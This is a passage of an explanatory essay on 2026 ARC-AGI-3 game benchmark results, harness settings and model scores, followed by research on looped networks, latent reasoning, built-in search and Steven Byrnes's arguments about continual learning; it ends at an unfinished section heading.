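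In the game cd82, for instance, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the container's direction determines which side gets painted, that the small picture in the top left corner is the target, and that copying it completes the level. The player then has to work out which turns and dips will produce the picture, and in what order.

The designers tried to make luck and stored knowledge useless. They avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also checked that each game differed from the others. Two games were probably too similar if one program that could play both was less than half the combined length of two separate programs.

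Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered including it only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that people have beaten every game, not that a typical person beats them all.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level it completes,

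level score = (h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels carry more weight.

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on each of five levels. A system takes 10 actions on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. With weights of 1 to 5, its score for the game is

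(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×0.25 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 = 31.7%.

Only moves in the game count as actions. Pressing a key to find out what it does counts as one action, but working it out beforehand counts as none, even if it takes an hour. This makes the benchmark a good measure of learning from little experience, but it also favours systems that simulate moves before making them. A system that learned a game entirely by trial and error could win every level and still score close to zero.

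### Failures in the spring of 2026

At the March launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, on the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43%. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, less than Opus 4.6.

To find out why, ARC Prize went through 160 recordings of these two models playing the public games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that coding agents compared each model's stated reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person then checked the findings. (GPT-5.5 didn't reveal its reasoning in the official test, so its recordings came from a separate mode that encouraged it to explain itself.)

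The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but did not infer a rule of the game from it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container first and then dip it.

The models also mistook games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a simulation of falling sand, and a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The models sometimes kept a wrong theory because it had worked once. In the game ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets.

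Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one without committing to it. In a game built around mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong. It didn't use the game's responses to choose between these ideas. These failures occurred mostly before planning could begin, because searching for winning moves is no use with the wrong rules.

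### What the harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and won commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of a 64×64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most the last 42 pictures, while some single levels take people about 50 actions.

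OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and its earlier conversation was condensed into a summary, a process called compaction, instead of being deleted. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

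In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a more elaborate harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score further, to 85.1% on the public games, by letting it write code and keep what it had learned in a memory system. The agents saved executable models of 22 of the 25 games.

ARC Prize preferred a plain harness because one designed for particular games may contain their solutions. In early tests, a specialised harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another game. ARC Prize also released a program that, like the tic-tac-toe table, plays perfectly without comparing anything. It scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

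OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no information about the games. A person playing cd82 remembers their earlier thoughts after each key press, so a harness that preserves reasoning is the fairer test of whether a model can learn a game. The plain harness also tests whether the model writes down what it will need later. ARC Prize now reports results for both and says a future AGI should be able to manage with the plain one.

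### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in September and came close to a perfect score on the semi-private games when the harness preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize's list and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) report that other leading models followed.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
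| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could win. With its reasoning preserved and its effort setting at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline covers only people who completed the level, so the comparison is with the typical successful player. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has understood a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person.

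Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it intended to do. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. In another it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes to two mechanisms in the order they have to happen. Choosing such a sequence in advance normally requires some prediction of what each change will do.

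These notes are good evidence of a world model and of planning, but weaker evidence of explicit reasoning, because Astra can record the plan it chose without mentioning the ones it rejected. Any comparison of plans could have happened in the hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, or in the network's activations.

The comparison is easier to see in tests where Astra could run code. In the maze game tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and patrolling guards. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Astra explicitly built a simulator, checked it and searched it, although the search ran outside the network. It didn't need these tools to do well, since it also did well on ARC Prize's official tests, which don't supply a code interpreter.

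### Could a system do this without simulating?

Astra's success shows that a system can master these games in few actions by building a model of each one and planning with it. It doesn't rule out other methods, so it doesn't show that modeling and planning are necessary.

Astra's effort setting partly tests whether it relies on hidden reasoning to simulate moves. If it does, reducing that reasoning should lower its score. With the standard harness, Astra's score fell from 62.7% at maximum effort to 17.5% at low effort, but rose to 35.2% at "none". With the harness that preserved earlier work, the setting hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even at "none", so it didn't need long hidden reasoning before each move. But at "none" Astra could still write in its replies and may have planned there, which could also explain why it scored higher at "none" than at "low" with the standard harness.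 The test also doesn't show what happened in Astra's activations.

The community leaderboard offers a rougher comparison between methods. Several of its best systems build simulators. Baseline1, which scored 99.0% on the public games, writes a Python model of each game, verifies it and plans with it. Tycho, which scored 100%, can hand over planning to a similar component. Retrodict, which scored 99.9%, is instead built around the rule that a theory must account for everything that has already happened in the game before the system acts on it. This is a rule for comparing theories, and a system could follow it without comparing moves.

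A simulator doesn't guarantee a high score. DreamTeam, a group of six agents that share an executable model of the game, scored 38.1%, while a system that mainly keeps a text file of confirmed knowledge scored 43.9%. The systems on this leaderboard use different language models, and their developers report the public-game scores themselves, so the ranking doesn't show how much simulation contributes. A controlled test would keep the language model and its memory the same and change only whether the system can predict the results of moves before choosing one.

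The games also make simulation unusually practical. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing moves until the player acts, and every level has a definite end. A model of such a game can be exactly right, so errors don't build up as they did when MuZero searched unfamiliar mazes with its learned model. Planning far ahead would help less where predictions soon go wrong.

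### Practice on similar games

Scores rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months, and better memory in the harness explains only part of the rise. Training may explain some of the rest. ARC Prize warned at the launch that a developer could generate large numbers of imitation games and train a model on them. The companies disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much they did this.

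Such training could teach a model how to approach the private games, but it would not provide the answers, because their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. The model could learn to try each control once, note what changes, and look for something that resembles a target. AdA, DeepMind's agent for a simulated 3D world, learned habits like these from billions of tasks and then adapted to new rules within minutes. A model with similar practice would still have to discover each game's rules, but its success would be weaker evidence of how it would cope in a domain unlike anything it had practised.

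Skill at grid puzzles doesn't automatically carry over to the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 had shown a similar gap in July, but OpenAI's experiment suggests that the harness alone can cause much of such a gap.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as a human. Astra meets that standard for these games if efficiency means the number of actions, but it cost more than people did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses, mostly for their time.

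### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize's annual competition limits computation much more strictly. Entries run on fixed hardware without internet access, so they can't use the large commercial models. Faisal reports that in the 4 December results, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and that contest's separate $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

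*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one of the leading entries worked. For the grid puzzles, several copies of an open language model independently wrote and tested programs that turn the inputs into the outputs, and another step inspected and revised their answers. For the games, each agent tested theories about the rules with short series of actions, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. Playing the test games didn't change the system's weights. The system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary design and training choices, with no single decisive component.

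Tufa Labs took a similar approach earlier in the year. Its winning entry at the June milestone had a small open model write and run Python, according to ARC Prize. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for a paper in which the model uses code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done, whereas most planners search possible futures. The record can reveal a rule that the model would otherwise have to guess, but the model still has to decide how to use the rule.

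The comparison of theories is unusually visible in these entries because anyone can read the files containing the candidate programs and discarded rules. One entry that didn't work this way, a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, far below the winners but above the best entry of 2025.

### Chollet and ARC Prize after Astra

In the April paper on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize argued that reasoning models are still limited by their knowledge. They wrote that such models could automate a field if they had enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check answers, but that people's ability to reason is not limited in this way. They considered machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" well out of reach.

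In its analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize accepts that Astra can work out how an unfamiliar game functions and achieve goals in it without instructions. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not call Astra an AGI. ARC-AGI-3 was never meant to prove that a system is an AGI, and its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

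ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and aims to release it in early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. Ruthenis asked for similar evidence in 2023, proposing the creation of a new field of science as proof of general intelligence.

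## Do networks with loops or built-in planning reason better?

The systems that mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games wrote down at least part of their planning as notes or code. Some researchers instead change the network, either by building a search into it or by running some of its layers several times before each output. Both changes add computation that could have gone into a larger ordinary transformer or a longer chain of thought, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the new design is better.

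### A tree search made of networks

AlphaZero's search follows rules that people wrote: it counts visits, averages values and combines the two in a formula. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, kept the tree but replaced these rules with small networks that learn where to look and what to record. Each position in the tree has a memory, a list of 128 numbers, in place of a visit count and an average. To choose a move, an MCTSnet repeats three steps:

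1. Simulation: starting from the current position, one network reads the memory at each position and picks a move. The real rules of the game give the next position. This continues until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Embedding: a second network turns the new position into a memory.
3. Backing up: a third network retraces the path and updates each memory, using its old contents, the memory of the position that followed, the move and any reward. It can also leave a memory almost unchanged.

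After a set number of simulations, a fourth network reads the memory of the current position and gives a probability for each move.

The training examples came from a conventional tree search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move. The training program compared MCTSnet's final probabilities with the recorded move, then worked backwards through MCTSnet's whole search and adjusted all the networks together, a method called end-to-end training.

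Gradient descent can't directly adjust the choice of simulated moves, because the network either tries a move or doesn't, with nothing in between. The program therefore rewards simulated moves that improve the answer. For example, if one simulation raises the probability of the correct move from 0.2 to 0.4, the error, −log p, falls from 1.61 to 0.92, and the moves tried in that simulation receive a reward of 0.69. Improvements in later simulations also count toward their reward, but with less weight.

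With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of levels in Sokoban. An ordinary tree search with a learned value network solved about 30% with 25 simulations and needed 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. Adding a learned policy to the ordinary search raised its score to about 65%.

The researchers also gave a copy of the MCTSnet a fake simulator that always returned the position it was given. This copy did as much computation as the original but solved fewer levels, so the original was using what it found in future positions. However, the original had the real rules of the game and had learned from a much longer search.

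TreeQN, which gwern cited against Byrnes in 2020, also has to learn the rules. The network (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, *TreeQN and ATreeC*, 2017) predicts the next hidden state and reward for every possible action, repeats this to a fixed depth, and passes the values back up the tree. It outperformed similar networks without a tree at pushing boxes and on a set of Atari games.

### Why built-in search did not become standard

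Networks without any planning structure soon did better. In their 2019 Sokoban study, Guez and colleagues compared their generic looped network, the one whose plans other researchers later decoded, with several alternatives, including ATreeC (a variant of TreeQN) and I2A, which feeds the results of simulated play-outs into a network.

| Network | Built-in planning | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
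|---|---|---|---|
| Generic looped network | None | 80% | 99% |
| Large network without loops | None | 14% | 96% |
| I2A | Simulated play-outs | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Tree of fixed depth | 1% | 57% |

The comparison controls for the amount of experience but not for computation. MCTSnet's 84% doesn't belong in the table because MCTSnet learned by imitating a search rather than by trial and error.

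Built-in planning can still speed up early learning when it suits the task. On simple mazes, a network designed around a standard route-planning method solved 80% after a million steps, compared with 30% for the generic looped network. After ten million steps, the generic network was slightly ahead, at 99% to 97%.

Search is also awkward to train. TreeQN tries every action at every step, so with four actions, a tree three moves deep contains 84 future states, and one ten moves deep contains about 1.4 million. Following only the promising branches would take less computation, but *Differentiable Tree Search Network* (Mittal and Lee, 2024) points out that a tiny change in the weights can then produce a different tree and make the error jump, and gradient descent needs the error to change smoothly.

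The network picks branches at random, favouring the better-looking ones, and is trained to minimise the average error. This restores smoothness but makes the training signal noisy, so a further technique is used to reduce the noise. The network outperformed TreeQN on a navigation task and a set of video games when training data was limited.

Built-in search also lacks the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at scale. MCTSnet was trained on one position at a time, presumably because every search builds a different tree. Searching over text would be harder still, because text branches so much and has no rules that determine what each word leads to.

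### Running the same layers again

A simpler design adds a loop without specifying what the network should compute in it. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. The first two layers process the text, the middle four repeat, and the last two produce the prediction. With 32 rounds, the text passes through 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers. In every round, the middle layers receive the original input and the result of the previous round. The number of rounds varied at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with few or many.

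On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 0% with one round of its loop and 42.1% with 32. It could write out its steps in both cases, so the loop supplemented written reasoning rather than replacing it. On HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a passage, the model came close to its best score with eight rounds.

Researchers can also stop the loop once further rounds barely change the prediction. With this rule, questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more rounds on average than high-school maths questions. Geiping and colleagues hoped that such a loop would explore several directions at once. When they plotted the activations across rounds, many settled at a fixed point, while others, such as those for a number in a maths problem, moved in circles. The loop therefore processes different words differently, but nobody has shown that these patterns represent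 options or a comparison between them.

To measure the effect of the loop, the researchers trained a version without it on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 10.2% on GSM8K and the version without the loop scored 2.2%. But the looped model uses nearly as much computation in training as an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters, so this comparison favours it heavily.

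### Loops at equal computation

Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ran a fairer test. They trained a 24-layer model with 1.4 billion parameters that passes the text through all its layers up to four times. They compared it with two ordinary models trained on the same data. One was the same size. The other had 72 layers and 3.9 billion parameters, so one pass through it takes as much computation as three passes through the looped model.

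| Test | 1.4 billion, no loop | 1.4 billion, three loops | 3.9 billion, no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 54.1 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| Sensible continuations (HellaSwag) | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |

Looping gave the small model most of the larger model's ability in maths and reading, but less of its knowledge, perhaps because extra parameters can store more facts. At equal computation, the larger model matched or beat the looped one on every test. The looped model also cost 1.4 times as much to train, though it has the advantage of taking up less memory. Marchenko and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

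The benefit of adding loops shrinks quickly. When Marchenko and colleagues trained a model with eight loops, the last four hardly reduced its error. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that in a four-loop model for writing code, the improvement from each loop dropped sharply after the second.

Marchenko and colleagues note that other recent work mostly finds that looped models perform worse than ordinary ones given equal computation. Some mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are exceptions. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) cites work in which looped models of this kind outperformed standard ones that took as much computation to train.

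### Loops or longer chains of thought?

A reasoning model could instead use a loop's extra computation to write more. Sukthanker and Cameron, who work at Microsoft, compared these options by adding loops to existing models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Running 8 of a model's 32 layers a second time means each token passes through 40 layers, which takes 1.25 times as much computation. The researchers therefore required a loop both to improve on the same model trained identically without it and to outperform the best other use of the same computation, including longer answers.

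Only the smallest model passed both. Its average score on two maths tests rose from 44.2% to 48.3% with the loop, and no unlooped version did as well with the same computation. The small model had scored low partly because it often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. A rule that stopped its reasoning early and made it answer raised the unlooped score to 54%, with no extra computation per token. When both versions used the rule, the looped one still scored higher, at 57.3% compared with 54.8%.

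Looping didn't improve the larger models, even ignoring the extra computation it requires. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 82.7% without the loop and 82.3% with it. Looping also didn't help the 4-billion or 9-billion-parameter model on harder tests. Those tests were hard enough to show a difference, since the unlooped 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points more than the 4-billion one.

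These models learned to use their loops late and from relatively little text, in most cases under half a billion tokens. Ouro, a family of looped models, had loops from the start and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model outscored an ordinary model, Qwen3-4B, on the 2026 AIME competition. But it used 2.63 times as much computation per token. With that much computation, Qwen3-4B could have written an answer more than twice as long, so the result doesn't show whether extra computation is better used for loops or for longer answers.

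Loops and written reasoning may also work best together. *LoopCoder-v2* reports that a loop added less than ten points to a model that answered without reasoning in text. The paper's explanation is that the text divides a problem into steps and the loop improves the work on each one, so the gains add up over the steps.

Companies have begun to release looped models, including a research version of Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether such models need all their loops. The researchers used 72 examples per task to fit a linear formula that predicts activations the model would otherwise compute by looping. Across four models and three tasks, this shortcut was at least as accurate as three full loops in seven of twelve cases and came within 2.8 percentage points in the other five. If a linear formula can replace part of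 the looping, that part is unlikely to be a search, at least on these tasks.

### Activations in place of words

A chain of thought is already a loop, but it passes only one token from each step to the next. Coconut, a method from Meta, passes on more. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed the last layer's activations straight back in as the next input, which they call a continuous thought. In GPT-2, the small 2019 model they used, each continuous thought consists of 768 numbers.

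Training starts with ordinary written solutions. In later stages, continuous thoughts replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on. The training program measures error only on the remaining text, so the thoughts can take any form that helps with the rest of the solution.

The researchers tested Coconut on school maths and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they designed to require search. For example, the model might be told that every dax is both a wug and a zug, that every wug is a blicket, and that Rex is a dax. It must then decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The real puzzles contain many more statements, most of which don't lead to the answer.

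| Version of GPT-2 | School maths | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Blank tokens, same gradual training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| No thoughts, same gradual training | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On the puzzles, the gradual training produced almost all of the large apparent advantage of continuous thoughts over written steps. The last two rows show that a model with this training but no continuous thoughts still scored 95.5%. On maths, continuous thoughts helped somewhat, but less than written steps did.

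Continuous thoughts also used less computation. Each one takes one forward pass, like a written token, and on the maths problems Coconut needed about a third as many passes as the full chain of thought. When Hao and colleagues trained other models to skip written steps, accuracy fell quickly. Coconut did better than these models with a similar number of tokens, and so with roughly equal computation, but the comparison covers only short answers from a very small model.

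Training is harder to speed up because the program has to compute each thought before starting the next, whereas it can process all the words of a written solution at once. The method also relied on written solutions early in training. Models trained on continuous thoughts from the first stage did no better than models that answered immediately.

### Several branches in one thought

Hao and colleagues also made the bolder claim that one continuous thought can hold several branches of a search. In the example, a written step has to name either wug or zug, but a list of 768 numbers could represent a mixture of the two, called a superposition, such as 60% wug and 40% zug. The next pass could then follow both. This would be breadth-first search, which explores all the options one step further before choosing.

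Their evidence came from interrupting the model and making it write its next step. In one puzzle with four possible first steps, the model gave the highest probability, 33%, to a concept called "lempus". After one more thought, it gave 87% to a concept that follows from a different first step, so it evidently hadn't committed to lempus. Theoretical work that *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) surveys supports the idea that a transformer can keep several lines of reasoning in superposition.

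*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tested whether models rely on this by training GPT-2 and three other pretrained models with Coconut, then making them answer the puzzles without any continuous thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Decoding the thoughts showed that the final answer was already the most probable concept in the first one. The models had apparently found the answer in a single pass and then copied it from thought to thought.

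By contrast, a two-layer model trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles solved 94.5% of them with its intermediate thoughts and 13.8% without. In those thoughts, the correct next step had the most weight, but the alternatives kept some. This comes close to explicit reasoning, since the model represents several options and follows them towards the goal before choosing one.

Width mattered more than depth for these models. A model with two layers and thoughts of 768 numbers solved 96.0% of puzzles, while one with twelve layers and thoughts of 320 numbers solved 72.4%. Both had about 15 million parameters. A thought presumably needs more numbers to hold several options.

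Ordinary training seems to discourage superposition, because it rewards a model for settling on one next token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, probability-weighted mixtures of tokens instead of single tokens. Within a few layers, the activations were almost the same as for the most probable token alone. Many of the mixtures also combined trivial alternatives, such as two kinds of bracket, which don't lead to different solutions. The tests covered only a few kinds of latent reasoning, so other training methods might preserve superposition better.

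### Tiny networks that revise their answers

Loops have had their most striking success in very small networks. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has only 7 million parameters, but ARC Prize (2025) reports that it scored 45% on the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper describing TRM won first prize for papers in that year's competition.

TRM works with three sets of numbers, which represent the puzzle, the current answer and its working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times using all three sets, then uses the notes to revise the answer. This gives the network repeated chances to correct mistakes, but it carries only one answer forward, and no part of the design lists alternatives.

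TRM builds on the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which divides the work between two networks that update at different speeds. TRM uses a single network for both jobs, so high scores on these puzzles don't require two networks.

The rounds of revision may not be essential either. Vakde's small transformer scored almost the same on both benchmarks without them. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, reached 20% on ARC-AGI-1 by training on one puzzle at a time, for about 20 minutes each. All three systems adjust their weights for the puzzles they have to solve, and this could matter more than the loop.

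ARC Prize's report does not compare TRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size and computation. Comparing it with a language model would be difficult, because a language model uses most of its computation to learn about other things. However, TRM's design has already been useful alongside language models. The winning ARC-AGI-2 entry of 2025 combined TRM-based parts with a language model that kept training during the test.

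### Planning in a learned world model

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a more thorough change. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, he says, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA turns what it observes into a compact list of numbers and predicts how that list will change, whereas a language model predicts the next word and a video model predicts the next picture. Given video of a car passing a tree, a JEPA can track the car and ignore the movement of each leaf.

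MuZero's hidden states work in a similar way, but MuZero learns them from the rewards, values and moves of a game, while a JEPA learns mainly by observation. In LeCun's plan, a second system uses the JEPA's predictions to choose its actions and learns from the results.

In an invented example, a robot has to move a cup. Its network represents the cup's present position as (1, 1) and the goal as (4, 1). The network predicts that pushing right will move the cup to (2, 1) and that pushing up will move it to (1, 2). The first position is 2 units from the goal and the second is about 3.2. The robot reasons explicitly when it compares these distances and pushes right because that brings the cup closer to the goal.

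Meta's version, V-JEPA 2, has controlled a robot that moved specified objects on command, including objects it had not seen before. This is evidence that such a model can handle new objects, but it doesn't show an advantage over language models. Transformer's article describes no test that gives both kinds of system the same task and the same amount of computation. For now, planning in learned world models works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

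The article gives one reason to think that language models need help. Transformers trained on driving directions in New York learned to predict the turns almost perfectly, yet their internal map was full of impossible routes. But a language model can also build a world model outside its network, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote a simulator for a maze game.

Investors are funding the alternatives heavily. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models that predict the effects of actions. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has raised $1 billion. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning without human examples.

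Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey also builds world models, compares today's general-purpose ones to GPT-2. World models will need far more data to improve as much as language models did after GPT-2, ideally first-person videos of everyday tasks. Such videos are much scarcer than text, so companies are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

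## Must new knowledge be stored in the weights?

Whatever a model's design, its weights normally stay fixed after training. It may solve a problem that nobody has solved before, but it retains none of the solution once the conversation closes. Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills while a system is in use. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) describes a growing sense that the lack of it is one of the largest gaps between people and AI. Science and engineering build on earlier results, so a system that works out a new idea also has to keep it and start from it next time.

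Fixed weights do have a practical advantage for safety testing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, evaluators currently test a fixed snapshot of a model, and their results stay valid until the next update. A model that changed while serving customers could drift from the version they tested.

### An invention that needs 500 insights

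Steven Byrnes raised this problem in 2020, in the discussion under *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*. Someone inventing a gadget might need 500 insights into how its parts affect one another, how it behaves in different operating conditions and where it fails. Most of these make sense only to someone who already has the earlier ones, so 500 people couldn't find one each. A human inventor stores each insight in long-term memory before moving on. A transformer holds a new idea only in its activations and has to work it out again on every pass. If each idea takes 30 layers, as Byrnes guessed, GPT-3 has room for three that build on one another, and 500 would need 15,000 layers.

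Byrnes concluded that going more than a step or two beyond the concepts in the training data requires putting new ideas "into the weights, not just the activations". He sketched a way to do this, in which a person working with the model notices a hint of an insight, writes 20 paragraphs that rely on it, trains the model on them, and repeats.

The calculation applies to ideas that a model can't understand without first understanding the ideas they build on, but not to results that it can read from its notes and use without deriving them again, as an engineer uses the formula for a lens.

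### Why imitation might not teach a model to learn

In March 2026 Byrnes returned to the subject with a narrower argument. He imagined a transformer that watches a deep Q network, an agent that learns Atari games by trial and error, as it goes from random play to skill over a million updates. The transformer trains to predict the agent's next move, and then its weights are fixed. Would it go on improving, as the agent would? Byrnes thinks not:

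1. The agent improves because its weights change, and each change builds on earlier ones.
2. The transformer's weights no longer change, so it would have to reproduce that process in its activations.
3. Training can only find the best imitation among the things that a transformer with fixed weights can compute.
4. No practical transformer can run another full-sized learning algorithm for millions of steps in its activations.
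5. The transformer may therefore copy how the agent played, but it won't keep improving until it plays far better than anything it saw.

An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the agent's own learning program and run it, but this would take an impossible amount of computation, which is why Byrnes includes the third step. The disputed step is the fourth. Byrnes accepts that a forward pass can imitate a few steps of gradient descent, so a future model might reproduce what a group of brilliant people would learn in a minute. He doubts that it could reproduce what they would learn in a century, and he says adding 10,000 passes of written reasoning would not change this.

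He applies this to people with an imaginary man called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and as he would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate well enough the process that changes Joe to keep imitating him through years of building a field that is absent from its training data.

Byrnes says he is not claiming that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. He takes no position on how much of the ability of current models, which also train by reinforcement learning, comes from imitation. His argument also doesn't rule out changing the later stages of training so that a language model learns continually, although he believes that this is impossible too. When readers pressed him, he made the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can't teach a model with fixed weights to learn continually either.

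### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes proposed removing everything about linear algebra from a model's training data and then putting textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Nobody has run this experiment, but he predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has to work through all of this in every forward pass with the same number of layers. A human student might need months to learn the subject, but her brain would change as she read.

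In the most substantial reply, a commenter pointed out that the limit on depth applies to each pass, not to a series of passes. After much work, a model might write that a matrix is a rule for stretching and turning arrows. The early layers of later passes could process that sentence quickly. An eigenvector is then just an arrow that the rule stretches without turning. For example, if a matrix doubles every arrow's width and leaves its height alone, a horizontal arrow is an eigenvector. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its early layers, and to try another when one fails.

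Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain such explanations, and that a model's notes would only add more text of the same kind. If no text could make eigenvectors comprehensible in one pass, the notes couldn't either. The commenter agreed with this inference, but thought it plausible that such a text exists for some near-future model. Nobody wrote the existing textbooks for a transformer's early layers, whereas a model could write dozens of explanations and learn which ones work.

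The theorems on chain of thought support the commenter in principle, since a transformer that writes enough steps can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can. Byrnes doesn't deny this. He says a model could follow such a procedure without understanding it, and that nobody would get useful science that way. The remaining factual question is how much a forward pass can absorb from a well-chosen explanation. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires learning as deep as the invention of linear algebra, because the field's main concepts are already well developed and models have read about them.

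### Learning with fixed weights in small cases

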